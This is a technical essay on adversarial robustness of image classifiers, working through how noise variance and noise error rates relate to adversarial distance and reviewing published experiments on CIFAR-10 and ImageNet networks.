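For a linear classifier, variance reveals the slope exactly. Suppose the margin on an input x is w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and |w| is its L2 length. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each input number changes the margin by a sum of independent terms. Their variances add up to σ²|w|², so the standard deviation of the margin is

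s = σ|w|

An attacker who can move the input a distance r does the most damage by moving directly against w, which lowers the margin by r|w|, or (r/σ)s. If the original margin is m, it reaches zero at the adversarial distance

d = m/|w| = σm/s

For example, let m = 1, |w| = 4.3 and σ = 0.1. Then s is 0.43, and an attack of length 0.5 can lower the margin by 2.15. The classifier errs once the attack is longer than 0.23.

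The formula has to include the margin because variance alone can't give a distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a task that shows this. Each image contains either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in images with a vertical line, and darker by a in the others. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by total brightness while ignoring the lines. In the version with four pixels, its weight vector has length 1 and its margin is 2a. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever a is, but the adversarial distance is 0.1 when a is 0.05 and 1 when a is 0.5.

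An experimenter can also get the distance from the noise error rate p, without looking at scores. Noise causes an error when it lowers the margin by more than m. Since the change in the margin follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the probability is p = Φ(−m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Replacing m/s with d/σ and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

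If p = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33 and d = −σΦ⁻¹(p) is 0.23, as in the numerical example. Ford and colleagues compare neural networks with this half-space formula. It requires only that the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it.

The distance grows slowly as the noise error rate falls. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a distance of 0.31, and one in a million gives 0.48. A linear classifier that errs on only one noisy copy in a million would therefore be open to an attack within the L2 limit of 0.5. If 10,000 noisy copies contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, so we can infer only from the formula that the distance is at least 0.34.

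With several rival classes, each has its own flat boundary, and the total error rate includes errors beyond all of them. Applying the formula to this total can therefore underestimate the distance to the nearest boundary, but can't overestimate it. With ten classes and a total error rate of 1%, at least a ninth of the errors must lie beyond the nearest of the nine boundaries, so its distance is between 0.23 and 0.31 at σ = 0.1.

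All these distances are in L2. In L-infinity, an attacker can change every input number by r at once, which lowers a linear margin by r times the sum of the absolute weights. Gaussian noise doesn't reveal that sum. In the example with |w| = 4.3, a classifier that puts all its weight on one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input numbers has an L-infinity distance of 0.23. If it spreads the weight evenly over all of them, the distance is 0.0042. Both classifiers have the same variance and noise error rate, but only the first withstands attacks at the standard limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

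### Curved scores

A neural network's score generally has curvature as well as slope. Near an input, one can approximate the change in the margin under a perturbation ε by

g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes. Choosing coordinates along the Hessian's principal directions turns the second term into half the sum of h_i ε_i², where each h_i is the curvature in one direction. Under Gaussian noise, ε_i² has variance 2σ⁴, so this term has variance (σ⁴/2)Σh_i². It is uncorrelated with the slope term, because an average over an odd number of Gaussian factors is zero. The two variances therefore add:

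Var = σ²|g|² + (σ⁴/2)|H|²

Here |H|² is the sum of the squared entries of H, which equals the sum of the squared curvatures.

Slope and curvature can produce the same variance but pose very different risks. For example, suppose two classifiers each have a margin of 1 at an input, and the noise has σ = 0.1. The first margin has a gradient of length 0.707 and no curvature. The second has no gradient at the input but curves downwards in one direction with a curvature of 10. Under the noise, both margins have a standard deviation of about 0.07. An attack of length 1 lowers the first margin by about 0.7 and the second by ½ · 10 · 1² = 5. The adversarial distances are 1.4 and 0.45, although the linear formula σm/s gives 1.4 for both.

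For short attacks the order reverses, since damage from slope grows with r and damage from curvature grows with r². Below a length of 0.14, the classifier with the slope loses more of its margin. If a score is exactly quadratic, the most that an attack of length r can change it is

s · √(r²/σ² + r⁴/(2σ⁴))

which is 1.2s when r equals σ and about 71s when r is ten times σ. Low variance thus gives good protection against quadratic scores only when the attack isn't much longer than σ.

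Variance also doesn't depend on whether the margin curves upwards or downwards, or on how the curvature is distributed across directions. If the second classifier's margin curved upwards instead, the variance would be the same, but every perturbation in the curved direction would increase the margin. The variance would also be the same if the curvature were spread evenly over 3,072 directions, with 0.18 in each, but an attack of length 1 would then change the margin by 0.09 instead of 5.

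Measuring the mean margin, and also the variance at a second noise level, helps to separate these cases. Noise shifts the mean margin by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures. This shift is 0.05 for the single curvature of 10 and 2.8 for the evenly spread curvature, but shifts can cancel if some directions curve up and others down. Halving σ divides the variance from slope by 4 and the variance from curvature by 16.

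A classifier can have strongly curved scores and a flat decision boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure the boundary's flatness by finding the largest ball that touches each point of the boundary from either side without crossing it, then taking the smallest radius among these balls. They prove that if this radius is large enough, the adversarial distance and the distance to the boundary in a random direction are related as they are for a linear classifier, up to constant factors. The condition is demanding, since with 3,072 input numbers the radius has to be more than 15,000 times the adversarial distance. It is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a network that fails it could still behave almost linearly under noise, and only experiments can show whether it does.

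### Gradients and fast ripples

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality relates variance to slope for any smooth score f, including one that is neither linear nor quadratic:

Var f(x + ε) ≤ σ² · E|∇f(x + ε)|²

The right side is the average squared length of the gradient over the noisy copies, multiplied by σ².

For an input with a single number, one can prove the inequality with Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, which have increasing degree, are uncorrelated under a standard bell curve and have a mean square of 1. With the noise measured in units of σ, the score can be written as a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …. Since h₀ is constant, the variance is a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …. The derivative of h_k is √k times h_(k−1), so the right side of the inequality is a₁² + 2a₂² + 3a₃² + …, which is at least as large as the variance. The same proof works for inputs with many numbers, using products of these polynomials.

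High variance therefore means that the margin has a large gradient somewhere. If the margin has a variance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the squared length of its gradient averages at least 50 across the noisy copies of the input, so at least one copy has a gradient longer than 7. This supports treating high variance as a warning sign, although the large gradient may be far from the original input.

Low variance doesn't prove that gradients are small. In the Hermite series, the gradient weights the degree-k term k times as heavily as the variance does, so a score that oscillates rapidly can have steep gradients and very little variance. For example, let the margin be 1 + 0.01 sin(10,000t), where t is the position along one direction. The slope reaches 100. At σ = 0.1, the Poincaré inequality bounds the variance at about 50, but the true variance is 0.00005, a million times smaller.

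This ripple is harmless on its own because it never changes the margin by more than 0.01, but it can mislead a gradient-based attack. Suppose the margin also falls steadily by 5 per unit of distance in a second direction, so that errors begin about 0.2 away. The gradient at the input has a component of 100 along the ripple and 5 in the second direction. If an attack follows this gradient, only about a twentieth of its step goes towards the errors, which is a form of gradient masking. Random noise largely averages out the ripple. The margin's standard deviation is 0.5, and σm/s gives the correct distance of 0.2, so the variance is a better guide here than the gradient at the input.

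### Distances from noisy copies to errors

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality drops this assumption and applies to an error set of any shape, but it answers a different question. It states that among all error sets with the same noise error rate p, a half-space has the fewest noisy copies near it. For any error set, the share of noisy copies within a distance r of an error is at least

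Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

This share reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(p). So if p is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p), which is how Ford and colleagues state the result. With p = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. Even if p is one in a million, at least about 60% are within 0.5.

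The bound applies to the median noisy copy, not the original input, although it contains the same expression as the half-space formula. The original input can be much further from any error. Suppose a classifier is correct on every point within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong on every point beyond. Noise at σ = 0.1 usually moves the image by a little over 5.5, and by more than 5.7 about 1% of the time, so the noise error rate is about 1%. A typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality. But the original image has an adversarial distance of 5.7, about 25 times what the half-space formula gives.

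That example is the limit of what a 1% error rate can prove about the original image without assumptions about the shape of the error region. If every point within 5.7 of the image were correct, and some points beyond that were too, noise would cause errors less than 1% of the time. So there must be an error within 5.7, but knowing this doesn't help someone defend against attacks of length 0.5.

The original input can also be closer to an error than the formula suggests, because a sliver of errors like the one in the disc example can come close to the input without adding much to p. Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee from similar geometry by replacing the original classifier with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

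The inequality is more directly relevant when the inputs are themselves noisy, for example because they come from a camera with Gaussian sensor noise. An attacker who perturbs such an image after the camera records it starts from a noisy copy. If the error rate under noise is 1% at σ = 0.1, almost all such images are within a distance of 0.5 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set.

### The direction of each inference

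The table lists what high or low variance implies under each result. The last row uses the variance of the 0-1 error, with p below one half.

| Result | High variance implies | Low variance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-loss bound | Some noisy input has a loss of at least μ + Var/μ | Nothing about the largest loss |
| Cantelli's inequality | Nothing about how common high losses are | High losses are rare under noise, but can exist |
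| Chi-square reweighting | A mild reweighting can raise the average loss substantially | A mild reweighting can't, but a single point can have any loss |
| Linear score | A short adversarial distance for a given margin | A long adversarial distance for a given margin |
| Quadratic score | Strong slope or curvature, which may or may not help an attacker | A small change in score if the attack isn't much longer than σ |
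| Gaussian Poincaré inequality | A steep gradient at some noisy input | Nothing about the steepest gradient |
| Gaussian isoperimetric inequality | At least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error | Nothing about the original input's adversarial distance |

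## Setting the noise scale in high dimensions

The half-space formula d = −σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the adversarial distance d from the noise error rate p and the standard deviation σ of the noise in each input value. Many experimenters instead describe noise by its total length and compare that with the length of an attack. The two descriptions can give very different impressions of the same noise, because Gaussian noise in an input with n values has a length of about σ√n. Noise ten times as long as an attack can therefore still have a very small σ.

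### The length and direction of noise

The squared length of the noise is the sum of the squares of n draws. Each square has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the sum has mean nσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2n). The length is therefore close to σ√n, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ however large n is. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy is at a distance of 5.3 to 5.8 from the original. Noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R behaves similarly, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, half of the volume is in the outermost 0.02% of the radius.

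The direction of the noise matters as much as its length. The squared components of a random unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same mean, so that mean is 1/n. The squared component along any direction chosen beforehand also has mean 1/n, so the vector's typical overlap with that direction is 1/√n. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. At σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of 5.5 but typically moves the image only 0.1 in the direction an attacker would choose.

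### The square-root gap

If the boundary is flat and a distance d away, a step in a random direction has to be about d√n long to cross it, because only about 1/√n of the step goes towards the boundary. The factor √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for the usual ImageNet input, where n is 150,528.

The exact ratio depends on how often the noise has to cause an error. Under the half-space formula, the ratio of noise length to adversarial distance is

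σ√n / d = √n / (−Φ⁻¹(p))

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers at a noise error rate of 1%, this ratio lies between 0.31√n and 1.07√n. The formula gives 0.43√n. They also measured the ratio on classifiers that separate handwritten fours from fives in images of 28 by 28 pixels. For a linear classifier, the average adversarial distance was 0.08, and noise of length 0.97 caused 1% errors. The ratio is 12, as the formula predicts for n = 784. It was about 11 for a quadratic classifier and about 10 for a cubic one.

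In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the result to other kinds of noise and to boundaries that are only approximately flat near the input. They tested VGG-19, an image network, on 30,000 ImageNet photographs, adding Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. At a noise error rate of 15%, the ratio was mostly between 0.5√n and 2√n, compared with 0.96√n from the half-space formula. It was above this range for some photographs with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white backgrounds are related to the network's decisions, which would mean that the directions of the noise and the boundary are related.

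### Attacks restricted to random directions

Between pure noise and a full attack is what Fawzi and colleagues called the semi-random regime in 2016. They pick m random directions and let the attacker combine these freely but use no others. The direction straight towards a flat boundary has an overlap of about √(m/n) with the space that the attacker can search, so the shortest successful perturbation has a length of about

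d√(n/m)

This equals d√n when m is 1 and d when m is n. An attacker who can use 1% of the directions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best one, so even limited control over its direction removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against noise.

The formula was checked on four image networks, with 1,000 images each. The measured lengths averaged within 1% of the prediction when a quarter of the directions were available, and were 4% to 10% above it when one hundredth were available. The experiment didn't cover the case of a single random direction, where the prediction depends most on the boundary being flat.

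Curvature matters more for noise than for a full attack because noise moves the input much further sideways, along the boundary. At a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature ρ departs from its flat approximation by about s²/(2ρ). For noise of length d√n, the departure is about nd²/(2ρ), which is small compared with d only if ρ is much larger than nd/2. Their theorem therefore requires a radius of more than 15,000 times the adversarial distance for a single random direction in CIFAR-10. The required radius is inversely proportional to the number of directions, m, so for 31 directions it is somewhere above 500 times the adversarial distance. In two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of trained networks, they saw little curvature except where the boundaries of two classes met, though a slice along one random direction can miss strong curvature in others.

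### Noise of a fixed length

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, a paper they revised in 2024, asked how a network can withstand large random perturbations and still fail under small chosen ones. Their first theorem concerns one input at distance d from a flat boundary. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R around the input, and R is at least d, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

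½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2)

For CIFAR-10, this limit is about 10⁻¹⁹² when R is twice the distance, 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at five times the distance, and 10⁻⁷ at ten times.

Further theorems show that a whole data set can be like this. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the classifier's boundary is a flat plane halfway between the centres, at a distance c from each. The balls overlap if c is less than 1, but in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is close to any plane through its centre, so almost every point is about c from the boundary and on the correct side. If the points are spread evenly, the three results are:

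- The classifier is correct with probability at least 1 − ½(1 − c²)^(n/2).
- An attack of length r succeeds with probability at least 1 − ½(1 − (r − c)²)^(n/2), for r between c and 1 + c.
- Noise from a ball of radius R causes an error with probability at most (1 − (c/(1 + R))²)^(n/2), for R greater than c.

With n = 3,072 and c = 0.1, the classifier is wrong on at most one point in ten million. An attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but about one point in ten million, yet noise of the same length causes errors at most 0.002% of the time. Sutton and colleagues also prove more general versions for other data distributions and for boundaries that are moderately warped planes.

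The gap between noise and attacks disappears in a variant without a margin, where each class fills half of a ball and the two flat faces touch. Typical points are then only about 1/√n from the boundary. The noise component perpendicular to the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so adding dimensions no longer makes errors rarer. If R equals the ball's radius, this component has the same spread as the points' distances from the boundary, and noise causes an error about a quarter of the time. Noise therefore rarely causes errors on vulnerable inputs when their distance from the boundary is small compared with R but large compared with R/√n.

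### The experiments with 2,000 perturbations

Sutton and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a separate small convolutional network for each pair of classes. They attacked each correctly classified image by computing the gradient of the loss once and moving along it in 256 steps up to an L2 length of 5. The shortest length that changed the prediction became the image's attack length. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed the prediction.

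They did the same with Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), a set of German traffic signs, and two ready-made ImageNet networks, for which they used 20,480 photographs. The table gives their results on test images. The first three columns are medians over several pairs of classes, and the flipped shares cover only images on which the attack had succeeded.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
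|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Open to attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Flipped by noise at 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Flipped by noise at 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Flipped by noise at 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The flipped shares are much higher than the noise error rates because an image counts as flipped after a single error in 2,000 draws. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same noise error rate, a flipped share of 40.57% would correspond to a rate of 0.026%.

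### What the half-space formula predicts

These results are close to what the half-space formula predicts for a flat boundary, so they don't show that noise is useless for predicting vulnerability to attacks. The table shows how large the noise has to be for a given noise error rate.

| Noise error rate | σ divided by distance | Noise length divided by distance, n = 3,072 | Noise length divided by distance, n = 150,528 |
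|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 18 | 126 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | 12 | 82 |

Noise has to be about 24 times as long as the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10, and 167 times as long on ImageNet, to cause errors 1% of the time. Noise at five times the adversarial distance should therefore seem harmless even when the formula holds exactly and the image is easy to attack.

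The second column doesn't depend on n. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of random noise samples needed to find vulnerable inputs grows exponentially with n. This is true if the length of the noise stays fixed as n grows, because σ then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If σ stays fixed, neither the noise error rate Φ(−d/σ) nor the number of samples needed changes with n. Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to defences such as randomized smoothing, but these defences usually keep σ fixed as n grows.

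### More flips than a flat boundary allows

The formula explains why noise flipped so few images, but it predicts even fewer flips than Sutton and colleagues found. If the boundary is flat and the noise is ten times as large as the distance to it, at most one CIFAR-10 draw in ten million should cause an error. Across 2,000 draws, at most 0.02% of images should flip, but 40.57% did. At five times the distance, none should have flipped. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack overestimated the distances.

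The attack certainly overestimated some distances to the boundary. In 25 of the 45 CIFAR-10 class pairs, noise no longer than the attack flipped some of the vulnerable test images, though never more than 0.26% of them. If the attack had found the true distance, no shorter perturbation could have changed the class, whatever the shape of the boundary. Some of this may be rounding, since the attack tried lengths in steps of about 0.02 and so assigned a length of 0.02 to an image 0.001 from the boundary. The pair of traffic signs with the shortest attacks, averaging 0.24, also had the highest flip rate at this noise level, 1.84%.

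A poor attack direction could explain the flips when the noise is ten times as long as the estimated distance, but rounding can't. With a flat boundary, an image has an even chance of flipping at least once in 2,000 draws when the noise is about 16 times as long as the true distance. The attack would therefore have to overestimate the distance by a factor of at least 1.6 on roughly 40% of the images. That is plausible for an attack that computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and never corrects its direction. Sutton and colleagues call its result an upper bound on the distance. For ImageNet, the factor would have to be about 11, but only on 1% to 3% of the images.

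They report two CIFAR-10 images in detail, a cat and an aeroplane, both with noise at ten times the attack length:

| | Attack length | Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance from the half-space formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.94 | 4.15% | 0.61 |
| Aeroplane | 0.39 | 0.2% | 0.20 |

If the boundaries are flat, the attack overestimated these distances by factors of about 3 and 2.

Curvature could produce the same numbers. Noise spreads over all directions, so its effect depends on the average curvature of the boundary. If that average is 1/ρ and the boundary bends towards the input, noise of length L acts as if the boundary were L²/(2ρ) closer. A radius ρ of about 130 times the distance to the boundary would give an image an even chance of flipping at ten times. This curvature is gentle, but far greater than the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues allows.

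However, the available measurements suggest that the average curvature goes the other way. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature for CIFAR-10 networks at boundary points near 50 test images. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. After ordinary training, the average curvature tended to be away from the image, which would make errors under noise rarer than with a flat boundary. After adversarial training, the boundaries were flatter. The paper studied different networks, and only parts of the boundary close to the image, whereas noise at ten times the distance reaches much further. Even so, the result makes overestimated distances the more likely main cause. Repeating the experiment with a many-step attack that minimises the length of the perturbation would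 help settle the question.

### Training on noisy images

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, drawing new noise each time an image was used. The noise came from balls of three radii, equivalent to a σ of about 0.06, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives medians over the same nine class pairs, calculated from their results on noise-free test images.

| Radius of training noise | Accuracy | Open to attack | Mean attack length |
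|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.83 |
| 3.2 | 95.05% | 96.79% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 85.65% | 96.07% | 0.83 |
| 32 | 84.55% | 97.73% | 0.95 |

The share of images open to attack rose instead of falling, and the stronger noise lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Noise of similar length drawn from a cube gave similar results. The longer attacks in the last row aren't clear evidence of a benefit because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, a less accurate network may misclassify the images closest to the boundary even without an attack, which removes them from the average.

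The one-step attack also makes the first two rows harder to compare. Mild training noise may smooth the loss so that a single gradient points more directly at the nearest error. The attack would then find shorter perturbations even if the true distances hadn't changed. The experiment therefore shows that noise training didn't stop a weak attack, but it doesn't show how the training affected the adversarial distance.

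### Choosing σ and reporting it

An experimenter who wants to learn about attacks of length r should choose σ in proportion to r and not match the length of the noise to r. With 10,000 noisy copies, a good starting point is

σ = r/2.3

If the boundary is flat, an input with an adversarial distance of exactly r then has a noise error rate of about 1%, which gives around 100 errors. For the usual CIFAR-10 L2 limit of 0.5, σ is about 0.21 and the noise has a length of 12, or 24 times the limit. The same σ is right for ImageNet at that limit, although the noise there is 167 times the limit.

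With 10,000 copies, a σ below about r/3.4 is too small, because an input at distance r would then cause fewer than three errors on average. Noise with the same length as the attack has a σ far below this. For CIFAR-10 and an attack limit of 0.5, that σ is 0.009, and a sample without errors would imply only that the distance is at least 0.03.

Margin statistics such as σm/s don't require any errors, so they work with a smaller σ. But if σ is far below r, they can miss curvature. Large noise can reach errors unrelated to the nearest boundary, so it helps to calculate the distance at two noise levels, such as 0.15 and 0.21. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, the half-space formula doesn't fit that input.

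For L-infinity attacks, the experimenter first has to convert the limit to an L2 distance, and the conversion depends on the classifier's weights. Franceschi and colleagues show that if the weights point in a random direction, the L2 distance to a flat boundary is about 0.8√n times the L-infinity distance. The CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 then corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.4, for which the rule gives a σ of 0.6. Noise this strong swamps an image whose values run from 0 to 1, so a noise test is poorly suited to this limit.

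A report of a noise test should give σ, n, the noise length σ√n, its ratio to the attack length, and the numbers of copies and errors. It should also state whether the experimenter clipped the noisy images to the valid pixel range, because clipping shortens the noise. Sutton and colleagues didn't clip the images they classified. If the attack length comes from an attack rather than a fixed limit, the report should name the attack, since a weak one makes the ratio look smaller than it is.

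## Testing whether noise statistics predict vulnerability

Noise with a suitable σ can reach nearby errors, but only a comparison with attacks can show whether the inputs or models that look worse under noise are also easier to attack. Several published experiments make some version of this comparison, mostly using the error rate under noise rather than the variance.

### Designing the comparison

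A comparison of inputs should use at least several hundred test images that the classifier classifies correctly. Misclassified images have an adversarial distance of zero and also tend to do badly under noise, so including them would raise the correlation without showing whether it holds for the other images. To estimate adversarial distances, it helps to run several attacks that minimise the length of the perturbation and keep the shortest one found for each image, since an attack can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. If gradient masking affects some images more than others, the overestimates can create or hide a correlation.

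Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If τ is 0.6, the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

The noise statistic also has to predict vulnerability better than measures that take less computation. Running the network once on the clean image gives two such measures, the margin and the confidence (the probability the network assigns to its prediction). *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent if its margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances from the decision boundary, and measures this with Kendall's τ. A linear classifier with two classes has a τ of 1, so noise can't improve on the margin's ranking. For a neural network, dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives another estimate of the distance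 that takes little computation.

A partial correlation shows whether noise adds anything to the margin:

τ(noise, distance | margin) = (τ_nd − τ_nm τ_md) / √((1 − τ_nm²)(1 − τ_md²))

Suppose that the noise statistic and the margin each have a correlation of 0.6 with distance, and 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation between the noise statistic and distance, controlling for the margin, is then 0.25, so most of the information the noise statistic gives about distance is already in the margin.

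Ranking images by variance alone can put them in the wrong order of vulnerability. Suppose two images have clean margins of 1 and 4, and noise with σ = 0.1 gives those margins standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. If the margins are linear, the adversarial distances are 0.5 and 1, so the second image has four times the variance but is twice as far from an error. A fair test should therefore report the variance, the noise error rate and the ratio of margin to standard deviation separately.

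The main difficulty in comparing models is having so few of them. With 1,000 images, chance alone rarely produces a τ beyond ±0.04, but with ten models it can easily reach ±0.4. Models that share an architecture or a training method also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

The result can also depend on the attack size. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated models' scores on a range of benchmarks, including tests of how closely they resemble human vision, with their robust accuracy at three attack sizes. Some correlations changed substantially as the attack grew stronger. If every model's robust accuracy is near zero at the chosen size, it can't be used to rank them, and the median adversarial distance is a better measure.

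### What researchers have measured

No study found so far reports a correlation between prediction variance under input noise and either adversarial distance or robust accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues compared this variance with the loss on ordinary test images. *Network Moments* (2020) derives expressions for the mean and variance of a network's output under Gaussian input noise, and uses them to construct noise that fools the network on average.

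Recent work has mostly used statistics other than prediction variance. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error under a given perturbation of its inputs. Like prediction variance, this measure treats the network as a black box, but it concerns average error, not the distance to the nearest error.

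The more direct evidence uses the noise error rate. Unlike variance, this rate also depends on the margin, so evidence that it predicts vulnerability to attacks only indirectly supports using variance.

### Comparing inputs

The main early support comes from Ford and colleagues, who found for each test image the σ at which noise causes errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Fixing the error rate and varying σ avoids the common problem that many images produce no errors at a single σ and so can't be ranked.

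The experiments used three versions of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4, and one with adversarial training. On ImageNet, they used an Inception v3 with ordinary training and another trained on noise, but none with adversarial training. According to the half-space formula, the distance to the nearest error should be 2.33 times the σ at which 1% of noisy images are misclassified. Most plotted points were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

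For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors on about 1.7% of the noisy copies, which implies an error at a distance of 0.11, close to the 0.12 at which PGD found one. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies. The network still misclassified the average, although it was only 0.33 from the original image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the remaining component must have been common to many of the errors.

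The plots are weaker evidence about individual images. Each point shows the median of 50 images, which hides much of the scatter. PGD searched only up to a distance of 1, so the plots can't distinguish between images with larger distances. Ford and colleagues describe the fit to the line without giving a correlation coefficient, and they don't compare it with the fit from clean margins.

At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which implies that the nearest such error is 0.25 away. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at a distance of 0.19. But an attack free to choose any class made the network predict an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary with the indri class were flat, the network would have classified about 38% of the noisy copies as an indri. An experimenter who looked only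 at the poodle errors would have overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of ten.

Ford and colleagues also attacked noisy images. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD on each copy and recorded the median distance from the noisy copies to an error. For all five networks, these medians were close to the largest values that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality allows for the measured error rates. The error rate under noise therefore predicts well how far an attack must move an already noisy image to cause an error.

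#### What noise adds to the clean margin

Han and colleagues' Taylor estimator provides a way to judge how much of the noise error rate can be predicted from the clean image alone. It uses only the margins and gradients at that image, treats the network as linear, and accounts for noisy copies that cross several decision boundaries at once.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the estimator came close to the result of sampling 10,000 noisy copies when σ was small, but became less accurate as σ grew.

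At small σ, then, the noise error rate adds little information beyond the margin and gradient of the clean image. At larger σ, it can add information about curvature and more distant errors. A second estimator, which averages the margins and gradients over noisy copies, was more accurate at larger σ and needed only about five copies. On a GPU that processed the copies in batches, this method took 2 seconds for 50 images, while sampling 10,000 copies of each image took 35 seconds. Sampling 10,000 copies of every image in the CIFAR-10 test set would take about two hours at that rate, so a proper test is computationally feasible.

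Han and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor substitute for the noise error rate. The two were not strongly correlated on ordinary ResNet-18 networks and only mildly correlated on networks trained with a penalty on large gradients. To see whether the noise error rate reflects visible features of the images, they selected the 25 most and 25 least noise-resistant images in each CIFAR-10 class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 58%, not far above chance, when they selected images by confidence instead. Noise-sensitive images tended to have neutral colours and objects that blended into the background.

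These results show that noise statistics contain information that confidence doesn't. Han and colleagues ran no attacks, so it remains untested whether this information helps predict vulnerability to them.

#### Random draws and attack directions

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared attacks with up to 700,000 random perturbations of the same size per image. An image counted as misclassified if any of these perturbations caused an error. On ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the random perturbations still caused errors on far fewer images than the attacks did, except when the perturbations were large.

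This gap is expected when noise and attacks have the same size, as in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues. Scaling Gaussian noise so that its largest change to an ImageNet photograph is 8/255 gives it a standard deviation (σ) of only about 0.007. If the boundary is flat, 700,000 draws have an even chance of finding an error when the boundary is an L2 distance of about 0.03 away, whereas an L-infinity attack of the same size can have an L2 length of 12. The result shows that random search is a poor attack, but the noise was too weak to test whether a larger σ would reveal the vulnerable images.

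To study perturbations between random noise and attacks, Rossolini defines directional perturbation risk. An attack first finds a perturbation in the direction of a unit vector v. The experimenter then draws Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, adds κv and rescales the sum to the length of the attack's perturbation. The directional risk is the probability that the result causes an error. The noise has no preferred direction when κ = 0, and a very large κ reproduces the attack. For inputs with D numbers, Rossolini uses D^(1/4) as a reference value for κ, which is about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10.

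The table shows results for attacks with an L2 length of 1.0 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, based on 2,000 photographs and 256 draws for each. FGSM takes one gradient step and PGD-20 takes 20. DN is Rossolini's attack, which averages gradients at noisy points around the current direction.

| Attack | Attack success | Directional risk at the reference κ | κ at which the risk reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
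| FGSM | 80.1% | 0.117 | 39 |
| DN | 95.7% | 0.128 | 31 |
| PGD-20 | 99.9% | 0.053 | 68 |

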